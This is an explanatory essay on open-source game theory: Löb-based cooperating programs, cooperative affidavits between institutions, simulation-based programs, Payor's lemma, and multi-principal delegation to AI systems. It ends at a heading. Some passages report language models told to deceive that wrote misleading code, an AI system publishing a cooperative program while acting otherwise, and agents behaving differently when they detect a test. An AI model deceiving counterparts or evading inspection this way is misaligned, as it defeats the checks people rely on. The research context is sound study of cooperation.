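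The game between CUPOD and CIMCIC shows why some of these questions are hard. CUPOD never exploits anyone, so it won't defect while CIMCIC cooperates. That leaves three possible outcomes. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If CUPOD finds a proof that CIMCIC will defect, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects by default. None of these outcomes is obviously self-fulfilling, so the bounded Löb theorem doesn't settle which one occurs.

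### An affidavit between two companies

Critch and colleagues sketch how two institutions might use the DUPOC result. Suppose two ferry companies, Alder and Birch, serve the same islands. Before the season starts, each must decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep a spare boat ready to rescue the other's stranded passengers or lease that boat out. Each company earns more by leasing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both keep a boat ready than if neither does. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which keeping the boat ready is cooperation.

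The companies do most of the work before signing anything. Each adopts a DUPOC-like policy: keep our boat if we have concluded that the other company will keep theirs, and otherwise lease it. Each company also needs staff and a culture that will carry out the policy. Then each sends representatives to inspect the other's policies, culture and personnel. The representatives' records have to be good enough to create common knowledge, meaning that each company knows how the other decides, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

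The companies attach these records to a signed document, which runs roughly as follows:

1. This document and its attachments are a self-evident and self-fulfilling prediction that Alder and Birch will both keep a boat ready.
2. People at both companies can read and understand the document and its attachments, so they can tell that the other company will keep a boat ready.
3. Once Alder concludes that Birch will keep a boat ready, Alder's policies and culture will lead it to do the same. The same is true of Birch with regard to Alder.
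4. So, by points 2 and 3, both companies will keep a boat ready.

Critch and colleagues call this a "cooperative affidavit". It is a statement of fact, not a contract. Neither company promises anything in it, so Alder cannot claim damages under it if Birch leases out its boat after all. The affidavit only triggers policies that both companies already have, without adding enforcement or changing payoffs.

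The argument is circular, as the paper acknowledges, because point 1 already contains the conclusion. Circular arguments are usually worthless, but this one works because the companies' decisions depend on what can be proved. If two people sign a statement that it will rain tomorrow, and give the statement itself as the evidence, they have shown nothing, because the rain does not depend on what anyone can prove. The inspectors have established, without assuming that anyone will cooperate, that if both companies can verify cooperation, both will cooperate. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, and the bounded version shows that reasoners with limited resources can get from that premise to the conclusion.

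The affidavit's wording goes a little beyond the mathematics, because it imitates the self-referring proof that Critch and colleagues were still looking for rather than the one they had. They thought finding such a proof might help people design DUPOC-like institutions.

A second, practical gap is that a board of directors has to be persuaded by a proof, whereas DUPOC finds and acts on any proof that is short enough. A director of Alder who, like many computer scientists, expected two DUPOCs to defect could read point 2 and conclude nothing about Birch. Alder would then lease out its boat, as its policy requires, and the prediction would be false.

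### Advice for institutions that are about to become transparent

Now suppose that Alder and Birch have CUPOD-like policies, so each keeps its boat unless it is confident that the other will lease its own. For years neither knows enough about the other to be confident of that, so both keep a boat ready. Then a regulator publishes both companies' operating manuals. Staff at each company can now work out that a prediction that both will lease would be self-fulfilling, so both companies lease.

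Critch and colleagues describe CUPOD-like institutions, which cooperate unless they can prove the other side will defect, as cooperating mainly because they fail to understand each other. They advise any institution that is going to reveal its inner workings, on purpose or by accident, to first consider moving to DUPOC-like policies and culture, under which it would defect unless it can prove the other side will cooperate.

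The outcomes in the table imply that following this advice is also in a company's self-interest. Suppose both companies are fully transparent and each chooses one of the two policies. If Birch has a DUPOC-like policy, Alder gets 2 points with DUPOC and 0 with CUPOD. If Birch has a CUPOD-like policy, Alder gets 3 with DUPOC and 1 with CUPOD. DUPOC is better for Alder either way, and the same is true for Birch. Self-interest therefore leads both companies to 2 points each when they choose between these policies, compared with 1 point each in the original game.

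But the advice has drawbacks. If Alder changes its policy and Birch does not, Alder ends up exploiting a partner that cooperates by default. DUPOC-like companies also defect while the companies are opaque to each other, because they have no grounds for concluding that anyone will cooperate. A company that changes its policy long before it becomes transparent therefore gives up the cooperation it would have had in the meantime.

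### Rewarding cooperation that others can check

DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify that the other side will cooperate, and a DUPOC-like company would do the same. Suppose Birch would keep a boat ready, but the decision rests on an unwritten understanding among three senior captains. Alder's inspectors cannot establish what the captains will do, so Alder leases out its boat, and Birch gains nothing from its willingness to cooperate. If Birch writes down how the captains decide and holds them to it, Alder cooperates. A DUPOC-like company thus gives its partners a reason to make their procedures clear.

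DUPOCs also reward agents that reward legible cooperation. Suppose a third company, Cedar, has a policy of helping any company whose help it can verify. Alder's own rule is short and easy to check, so Cedar will help Alder. Alder can see this from Cedar's policy and helps Cedar in return. The general result behind this is Critch's 2016 theorem about G-fair agents. Critch and colleagues imagine that DUPOCs could strongly influence any population that contains them.

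A DUPOC cooperates even with CooperateBot, which helps everyone, including defectors. An agent can therefore get the full reward without checking anybody, which limits the pressure on agents that deal with DUPOCs. PrudentBot is stricter and defects against CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues note that PrudentBots might drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

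An institution's legibility also depends on the resources of whoever is checking it. DUPOC(10) cannot verify even that CooperateBot will cooperate. Similarly, a small firm with two auditors may be unable to verify a large firm's procedures, and if it followed a DUPOC-like policy, it would then defect against a perfectly reliable partner.

### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Critch and colleagues see the affidavit as a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people act on it. Löb's theorem is about this kind of statement. The logician Raymond Smullyan illustrated the theorem with a cure that works only if the patient believes in it, and used the theorem to argue that the cure must work.

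Social scientists have studied self-fulfilling prophecies for decades, for example in teachers' expectations of their pupils and in conflicts between states. The paper discusses economics at the greatest length. Suppose a government has fixed its currency's exchange rate. If enough traders expect it to abandon the fixed rate, they sell the currency, the central bank uses up its reserves buying it, and the government has to abandon the rate. Maurice Obstfeld showed in 1986 that, under some conditions, a crisis of this general kind can be purely self-fulfilling, without any unsustainable policy behind it. Other economists have made similar arguments about debt crises and frozen credit markets.

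Paul Krugman argued in 1996 that the currency crises of the 1990s were weaker evidence of self-fulfilling prophecies than some researchers had claimed. He thought it was very hard to distinguish a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable. Critch and colleagues quote him and take the dispute as a reason to develop a more rigorous theory, which should also cover prophecies that nearly fulfil themselves but don't.

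The paper's own contribution is to explain how the players know what to expect. According to the paper, economists' models typically either let the players interact repeatedly or assume an equilibrium without specifying how each player learns the others' strategies. Open-source agents learn them by reading the code, so a self-fulfilling prophecy can occur in a single encounter.

The fit with currency crises is loose, though. In the usual story of a self-fulfilling crisis, the same traders and government could have ended up with or without a crisis, depending on what people happened to expect. But when two CUPODs with a large k interact, their code allows only one outcome. The theorems could therefore help explain how a prediction makes itself come true, but not why a crisis breaks out in one year rather than another.

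Another question is which prophecies an agent should act on. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, an online discussion of the two theorems, suggests reading "provable" loosely as "probable", perhaps according to a prediction market. Someone who acts to bring about an outcome because it is probable makes it more probable. If the outcome is terrible, that person is going along with "self-fulfilling doom", as CUPOD does with defection, when they could be pushing against it.

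### What a Nash equilibrium already assumes

The economist Hervé Moulin also calls Nash equilibria self-fulfilling prophecies. If all the players expect the same equilibrium, none gains by departing from it. Critch and colleagues ask how the players could come to expect it in a game they play only once.

Suppose a mediator recommends an equilibrium to two players. Player 1 has no reason to depart from it as long as Player 2 follows it, but Player 2 will follow it only if she expects Player 1 to do so. If Player 1 suspects that she will choose something safer, he may adjust his plan, and she may anticipate this and adjust hers. Further discussion may not settle their plans, or it may settle them on something other than the mediator's recommendation. One could instead define the equilibrium as whatever the players converge on. Under either definition, the players understand each other rather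 well by the time they reach it.

Critch and colleagues argue that the players could use this understanding to do better than the Nash equilibrium. Institutions and some software can change their own rules, so they could adopt DUPOC-like commitments and reveal them through whatever channel would have given them the mutual knowledge needed for the equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would then get 2 instead of 1. Discussing the commitments could lead to an endless regress, but the bounded Löb theorem shows that such a regress can sometimes be resolved in a single step.

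The Prisoner's Dilemma is an awkward example for this argument. Defecting gives each player a better outcome whatever the other does, so the players can reach the Nash equilibrium without knowing anything about each other. The argument applies better to games in which each player's best move depends on the other's, such as two companies choosing a shared technical standard.

Even in those games, a player can know what another will do without knowing how they decide. Alder may have seen the signed lease for Birch's boat and be certain that Birch will defect, yet have no idea what Birch would have done if Alder's policy had been different. DUPOC requires knowledge of how the other player decides. Critch and colleagues claim only that the transparency behind a Nash equilibrium might often be enough to reveal commitments too.

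### How closely does a company resemble a program?

Unlike source code, which a computer executes exactly as written, bylaws leave many decisions open and contain phrases such as "reasonable efforts" that people have to interpret. Critch and colleagues partly allow for this by having the inspectors examine culture and personnel as well as written policy. But that makes the inspectors' task much harder, because nobody knows how to derive theorems from a company's culture. The closest match to the model is probably the decentralised autonomous organisation, a body whose rules run as software. The paper mentions these organisations as a possible application if they ever become economically important.

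Critch and colleagues reply more fully to the worry that companies do not reason in formal logic. Their proofs require agents that can represent numbers and computations, derive new beliefs from old ones, and treat those derivations as objects that require time or space. They regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, since any reasoner without them would become more powerful by acquiring them. A company arguably has them in a rough form, since it can commission a report, audit the report, and budget for the audit. Critch and colleagues also concede that we should not expect agents without these abilities to behave as the theorems predict.

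Staff who break the rules are a bigger problem. When Alder's manager decides, the manager knows that Birch will keep its boat ready and that leasing out Alder's would earn the company 3 instead of 2. Unlike DUPOC, which can only follow its code, the manager can change course, and the affidavit contains no penalty for doing so. Alder can discipline managers who break its policy, and Birch's inspectors can check that it does. The arrangement then depends partly on enforcement through each company's internal rules, which makes it closer to a contract than it first appears.

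Such checks work only if they would reveal a change of plan. If both companies could always change their moves undetected, they would be back in the ordinary game and both would lease. This follows from a theorem by Duclaux and colleagues, who apply the idea to testing. If one player sees only how the other behaves in a set of tests, the other can behave differently everywhere else. Testing deters this only when the player being tested cannot tell a test from the real thing, and companies usually know when they are being inspected.

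A program or institution that inspects another only superficially is easy to deceive. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other. Many entrants wrote programs that looked for text meaning "I will cooperate with you" and cooperated if they found it. Filan doubts that this quite makes sense, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing when a program has little computing power for analyzing its opponent. A program could contain the text and defect anyway, just as a company could publish a code of conduct and ignore it. The 2022 paper offers no solution to deception, because it assumes that each institution can see the other's true procedures.

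Finally, inspectors get a strong belief rather than a proof. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, because whatever it proves is true, but an inspector's belief can be well supported and still false. Critch and colleagues reply that a version of DUPOC that reasons about probabilities gets similar results. They also treat agents that can read each other's source code as the limiting case of agents that understand each other imperfectly. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) had taken the same view, noting that real agents normally know something about each other from outside the game.

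Duclaux and colleagues tested how much cooperation depends on full transparency by giving eight programs only partial information about their opponents. Opponents can exploit a version of DUPOC that acts on such information, since it may be wrong about which program it faces. The programs could still cooperate, but more cautious ones needed more information. Those that required at least a 50% chance of facing a suitable partner could sustain full cooperation when the information removed 7% or 14% of their uncertainty about the opponent, depending on the type of information. When the required chance was 80%, the figures rose to 57% and 48%, respectively. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete transparency. These thresholds rest on an unproved assumption about proof lengths, and companies are very different from small programs. But if companies behave at all similarly, one that insists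 on proof will cooperate only with fully transparent partners, while one that accepts good odds will find more partners but sometimes be exploited.

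## Do the results hold for agents that can be built?

DUPOC, as Critch and colleagues wrote it, is too slow to play a game. It checks strings in alphabetical order, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. The proofs it needs to find are much longer than ten characters, but even strings of up to ten characters are too many to check. An alphabet of 100 characters gives about 10²⁰ of them, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years.

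### Trying likely proofs first

Critch and colleagues reply that a program can try likely proofs first, because the bounded Löb theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs first check the known proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, the game ends in a fraction of a second. More flexible programs could use heuristics like those in existing proof software.

The known proof has to match the opponent's code, though. Verification is fast when designers agree on a common standard, but the search takes longer when they want more freedom in how they write their programs. DUPOC is also slow against opponents that defect, because there is no proof to find and it has to try every string before it stops searching. A designer could add a time limit after which the program defects. Nobody could exploit this program either, since it would still cooperate only if it found a valid proof. But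 its opponents could no longer assume that it finds every short proof, and would have to show that it finds the relevant one in time.

AI systems can now find many proofs of this kind. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) gives handwritten, computer-checked proofs of how nine programs play against each other. An AI pipeline then proved 40 of the 45 results on its own. This suggests that exponential search is not the real obstacle when the programs are short. However, the pipeline worked outside the game, whereas DUPOC would have to find its proof during the game, about whatever opponent it met.

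### Running the opponent's program

The main alternative to proof is simulation. Cooper and colleagues describe a simple way, proposed by Oesterheld in 2019, to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program and copies the result.

Suppose two such programs play each other and ε is 0.05. The first program usually runs the second, which usually runs another copy of the first, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain, so a chain contains 20 runs on average. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the move of the program it ran, so both programs cooperate with probability 1.

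Defecting against such a program scores worse than cooperating with it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a program that always defects gets 3 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.1, but it would get 2 by cooperating. The simulating program loses a little in this match, averaging 0.95 points instead of 1, which DUPOC never does.

DUPOC has to prove that its opponent will cooperate, while the simulating program only has to run it. The simulating program therefore treats two opponents that behave the same way alike, however complicated their code is. Cooper and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. But simulation requires an opponent that eventually stops running and enough computing power to run it many times. It also fails if the opponent can tell a simulation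 from the real game, because the opponent could then cooperate only when simulated.

Critch thinks proofs take less work than simulations. In his 2023 forum post *Acausal normalcy*, he argues that two agents can each write a self-validating argument about the other, whereas simulations end up nested inside one another. Which method takes less work depends on the opponent. If the agents already have a short proof, checking it takes less work than running a large program 20 times. If nobody knows how to prove anything about the opponent, running it may be the only option. Oesterheld showed that the two kinds of program can cooperate with each other, so designers don't all have to choose the same method.

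Simulation is harder with three players because each program has two others to run, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 0.05, that is 1.9, and the expected number of simulations grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the round it has reached in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs in earlier rounds, by removing numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it to them. Every simulation is in an earlier round than the program running it, so the process always stops. Many of the simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse the results, the expected running time is finite and polynomial in 1/ε, but without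 reuse it is infinite for small ε.

With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give every player more than their threat point. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based program can sustain all of Tennenholtz's equilibria. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. If pirate 1's program defects at random three-quarters of the time, it also defects in three-quarters of the other two programs' simulations, but those simulations don't match what it does in the real game. The other programs therefore punish at the wrong times, and pirate 1 averages more than 10.6 pieces whatever punishment they use.

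### A DUPOC that cooperates 95% of the time

Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version of DUPOC. It searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. When k is large, the bounded Löb theorem implies that two copies both find a proof.

Both programs then cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.95, each program defects 5% of the time. Those defections affect at most 10% of games, so both programs cooperate at least 90% of the time. If their random choices are independent, the figure is 0.95², or 90.25%. Either way, each program averages 1.95 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, compared with 2 for ordinary DUPOCs. The guaranteed rate of mutual cooperation drops to 20% when q is 0.6 and to zero when q is 0.5.

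Critch and colleagues present this theorem as evidence that their results don't depend on the rigidity of logic, but it supports only part of that claim. Although the program acts at random, it still needs a valid proof about its opponent's probabilities. An inspector who is 95% confident that a company will cooperate has no such proof, so the theorem doesn't show that agents relying on ordinary evidence would cooperate.

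### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma gives a simpler route to cooperation for agents that use proofs. It says that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x, where x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch interprets □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. The lemma applies to a group that cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy. The proof starts from the fact that if such a group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy, and so it cooperates. This means that the group is trustworthy, and because the system has now proved this, the group cooperates.

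Payor's lemma doesn't need the self-referring sentence Ψ because the agents' rule already refers to what would follow from a proof that they cooperate. *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains that Löb's theorem starts from a proof that x is true if x is provable, while Payor's lemma starts from a proof that x is true if that conditional is provable.

In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch applies Payor's lemma to three agents, A, B and C, which may use different proof systems. E is the statement "all three cooperate", and it counts as provable only if all three systems prove it. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves "if E is provable, then E". So if all three systems prove that sentence, all three agents cooperate. This is the lemma's premise with E in place of x, so the lemma implies that all three agents do cooperate.

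An odd consequence of this rule came up in the comments on the post. An if-then statement with a false first half counts as true, so an agent that proved "E has no proof" would cooperate even if another member of the group was going to defect. This can't happen with proofs of unlimited length, because a consistent system can never prove that a statement has no proof at all. But it can prove that a statement has no proof *up to a certain length*, so a designer who limits the searches has to choose the limits carefully, or the agent may cooperate with a defector. In the same comments, Critch sketched a bounded version of the lemma using short, medium and long proofs, but said he had not yet worked out the exact lengths.

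A version for agents with uncertain beliefs is also incomplete. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) proves a lemma that uses probability in place of provability, although earlier work had seemed to rule out a probabilistic form of Löbian cooperation. Its author had not confirmed that the lemma's assumptions were reasonable.

### What happened to the ten open problems?

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems in their 2022 paper. Duclaux and colleagues have answered problems 3, 6 and 9 for their own proof system and linked problem 5 to an unsolved question in logic.

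Problem 3 asks what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Critch and colleagues considered an argument that the two programs should make opposite moves because they look like mirror images. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. They thought this argument wasn't quite valid, because the proof checker inside the programs might treat the letters C and D differently. Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system that treats them identically. In this system, swapping the two actions throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so each program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does, and the symmetry argument works for every k. The result doesn't automatically extend to a system that treats the two actions differently.

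Problem 6 concerns the game between DUPOC and DIMCID, and its answer follows from the fact that DIMCID always defects when k is large. Problem 9 is whether a version of PrudentBot with limited computing power exists, and Duclaux and colleagues construct one.

Problem 5, the game between CUPOD and CIMCIC, remains difficult because one program may need to prove that the other's search failed. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show why this takes a lot of computation. AntiBot searches for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. It therefore defects, so "AntiBot defects" is true but can't be proved within AntiBot's own search limit.

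How much longer such a proof would have to be depends on how many characters a system needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to n characters ends in a contradiction. Logicians have known since around 1980 that the number is at least n raised to some positive power. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, no one has determined whether about n characters are enough, and several of their results depend on the answer.

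The same difficulty affects problem 10, which adds a third move, "encroach", that is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Solving it requires a program that first tries for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches only if both fail. The program's second search depends on the first one failing, so an opponent may have to prove that the first one failed.

Researchers have made partial progress on some of the other problems. Problem 1 requires the self-referring proof of Löb's theorem, which Payor's lemma doesn't supply. The population simulations by Duclaux and colleagues partly answer problem 2, on when DUPOCs lead a whole population to reward legible cooperation. Problem 4 is to write a DUPOC that runs on an ordinary computer and cooperates with its copy. Duclaux and colleagues proved how their programs behave without running them, because the proof search is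 impractical. Problems 7 and 8 are to find a general method of calculating the proof lengths that each game requires. Many of the outcomes in the new library hold only for "sufficiently large" k, with no figure given.

### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can write programs for these games and read those of their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such code. They took 239 programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players meet repeatedly. Each model had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In a harder version, they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often give away the strategy. In the hardest version, they replaced every name with a meaningless string.

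| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Reasoning made a big difference. Without it, Mistral Small scored only 40.2% on the original code. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do. But the task is much easier than DUPOC's. The opponent always cooperates and never reads the program, so the models don't have to reason about two programs that each depend on the other.

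In a second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both models submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each model could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's code during play. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

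All three types of model did best against the cooperative ones. The deceptive and payoff-maximising models exploited the cooperative models, but only moderately. Only the deceptive models often wrote code mainly to mislead the opponent. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of programs after the first stage as not reacting to the opponent's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if the more successful ones became more common. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could form stable populations. They also ran the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses points when the other takes a coin of their colour. In that game, the payoff-maximisers took over completely.

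This is weak evidence that reading code makes language models cooperate. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up as variants of Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for Tat works without the opponent's source code because the game is repeated. A one-shot game would be a better test. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment by Adrian Hutter, in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not reach cooperative equilibria.

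### Is reading a network's weights the same as reading its code?

A neural network's weights, together with the software that runs them, are a program. Duclaux and colleagues include weights among the things that players could reveal to each other, along with software code and company bylaws. So in principle, the theorems apply to neural networks too.

Having a network's weights helps with some strategies more than others. A program can easily check whether another network's weights are identical to its own, as Tennenholtz's program does with text, but a little extra training would break the match. It can also run the network, as Oesterheld's simulating program would. But DUPOC needs a proof of what the network will do, and defects without one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner treat a model's weights as opaque, and their players reveal the short program that the model writes.

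That program is easier to read, but it is a commitment only if it controls what the agent does. An AI system could publish a cooperative trading program and then place its orders some other way. The other side would also have to check the system around the program, just as a company's inspectors have to check whether staff follow the bylaws.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could also be prompts, which people write and a language model interprets. Prompts are easy to read, but predicting what the model will do with them still requires running or analysing the model.

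Agents might also cooperate based on much less information, such as knowing that they are built on the same model. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde mentions a paper whose title states that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate.

### When readable commitments collide

Readable commitments can also make conflict worse. Suppose two programs have to divide 10 points, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. If one program's code shows that it will always demand 6, its opponent does best by demanding 4. Both designers may submit programs that always demand 6 for this reason. Both then get 0, even though each program can read the other's code perfectly. A designer could instead write a program that gives way to firm demands, but this would reward opponents for making them.

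Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on "safe Pareto improvements" offers a partial remedy. These are changes to the players' instructions that in every case leave each player at least as well off as without the change. In this example, both designers could add a clause under which each program takes 3 points, instead of getting 0, if their demands clash and the other program has the same clause. The demands stay the same, and the clause has no effect if they are compatible. The designers don't have to agree on a fair division or on how likely a clash is.

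The guarantee holds only if the clause doesn't change the demands. Because the clause makes a clash less harmful, a designer who would have settled for 4 might now insist on 6. To rule this out, the other side would need to know what the designer would have demanded without the clause, and they may not be able to tell that from the finished program.

"Surrogate goals", which Tobias Baumann proposed in 2017, have a similar weakness. An agent that expects threats adopts an extra goal that it doesn't really care about, and makes this goal slightly easier to threaten than its real ones. Opponents then threaten the extra goal, and do no real harm if they carry out the threat. But they will choose the extra goal only if they believe that the agent will give in to threats against it as readily as to threats against its real goals.

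### Uptake in cooperative AI

Researchers in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, have mostly used open-source game theory to model AI systems that can inspect one another. Cooper and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium and similar concepts may be less relevant to such systems, because game theorists developed them without mutual transparency in mind. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda includes the questions of how to construct cooperative programs automatically, when agents would want to reveal their code, and what they could achieve with only partial access to each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, whose funders include the Cooperative AI Foundation, recommend open-source games as a way to design safer multi-agent systems. Submitted programs would let regulators and security teams inspect an agent's strategy before the agent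 acts.

Tewolde asks more broadly which kinds of infrastructure help AI agents reach outcomes that benefit all of them. His agenda began with CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms that sustain cooperation between language-model agents.

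## How should one AI system serve several people who disagree?

Two institutions that can read each other's rules still make their own decisions. They could instead hand some decisions to a single AI system that acts for both. This is an example of multi-principal delegation, in which several principals jointly hand decisions to one or more AI systems. "Principal" is the economists' term for a person or organisation that an agent acts for. A couple who buy one household robot delegate in this way, as would two nations that built a powerful AI system together instead of racing to build one each.

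Critch began studying a single system shared by several principals in 2017, a year after he proved the bounded Löb theorem. He wanted to know how much the system should favour each principal when they disagree about the facts as well as what they want.

### Harsanyi's theorem and its hidden assumption

The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that whoever decides for the group does the same, and also respects unanimity (the "Pareto principle"). Then, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises the theorem, the decider's ranking has to be utilitarian. For two people, it maximises the expected value of

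w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each person counts. The theorem leaves the choice of weights open.

Critch admires this result. In a 2020 interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP, he said that he had once expected to find many other reasonable ways of combining people's preferences, but that a lot of the candidates turned out to be equivalent to weighted sums. But he also pointed out that Harsanyi assumes, without saying so, that everyone has the same beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

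Economists have long known that serving several people at once is harder when they disagree about facts. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites a 1979 paper by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser, whose title refers to an impossibility for groups that combine their beliefs and values separately. Critch studied a system that continually observes the world and acts on what it observes.

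### Why fixed weights fail

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to sharing.

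No robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can follow this policy. Whatever the cake's colour, such a robot gives it all to Alice if her weight is more than two-thirds, gives it all to Bob if her weight is less than one-third, and splits it if her weight is in between. Even when the weights produce a tie and the robot can choose either option, at least one owner expects no more than 20.

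A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Here each principal judges the policies by their own beliefs, before the system starts. Critch's theorem is that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always chooses the action a that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a].

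Here o is everything the system has observed so far, and P₁(o) is the probability that principal 1 assigned to those observations beforehand, taking the system's own actions as given. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the utility principal 1 expects, given o, if the system takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards.

So the system multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the system later observed. With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Giving Alice everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁(o) equals P₂(o), so the weights stay in the same proportion and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

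The proof has two main steps:

1. **Find the weights.** The system can choose between any two policies by a random draw at the start, so it can also achieve any average of their expected payoffs. The achievable pairs of payoffs therefore form a convex shape, one without dents. Every Pareto-optimal point lies on its edge, and every such point maximises some weighted sum w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].
2. **Split the sum by observation.** Principal 1's expected payoff is an average over everything the system might observe, and each possibility o counts in proportion to P₁(o). The part of the weighted sum that belongs to o is therefore the formula above. What the system does after seeing o affects only that part, so it should choose the action that makes it largest.

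Critch describes the mathematics as basic facts about convexity and linear algebra, and thinks this suggests that other easy results may be waiting nearby.

### A bet that never stops

Suppose the ferry companies Alder and Birch buy one scheduling system that starts by giving them equal weight. Every morning, Alder puts the probability of a rough sea at 0.8, and Birch puts it at 0.2. The system observes the sea each morning, and it is rough three mornings in a row.

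| Rough mornings so far | Probability Alder gave to this | Probability Birch gave to this | Alder's weight to Birch's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 to 1 |

Now the system has to send its only spare boat to one of the companies. The boat is worth 1 point to Alder and 10 to Birch. With equal weights the system would send it to Birch, but at 64 to 1 in Alder's favor it sends it to Alder. Each calm morning would divide the ratio by four, so three would restore equal weights.

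This amounts to a running bet on the weather, with influence over the system as the stake. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare it to a $100 bet between two people on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else either of them will do, but it determines whom the person holding the money should pay. The system's policy isn't Pareto optimal as long as it could settle another bet that both principals would like to make.

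A shared system that comes to trust Alder's weather forecasts more than Birch's also, more surprisingly, gives more weight to what Alder wants. Critch notes that the system behaves like someone who is unsure which of two combinations of worldview and goals is correct, and who updates on the evidence. He suggests that people who feel they have discovered a moral truth by observing the world may be doing something similar.

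### The frozen lake

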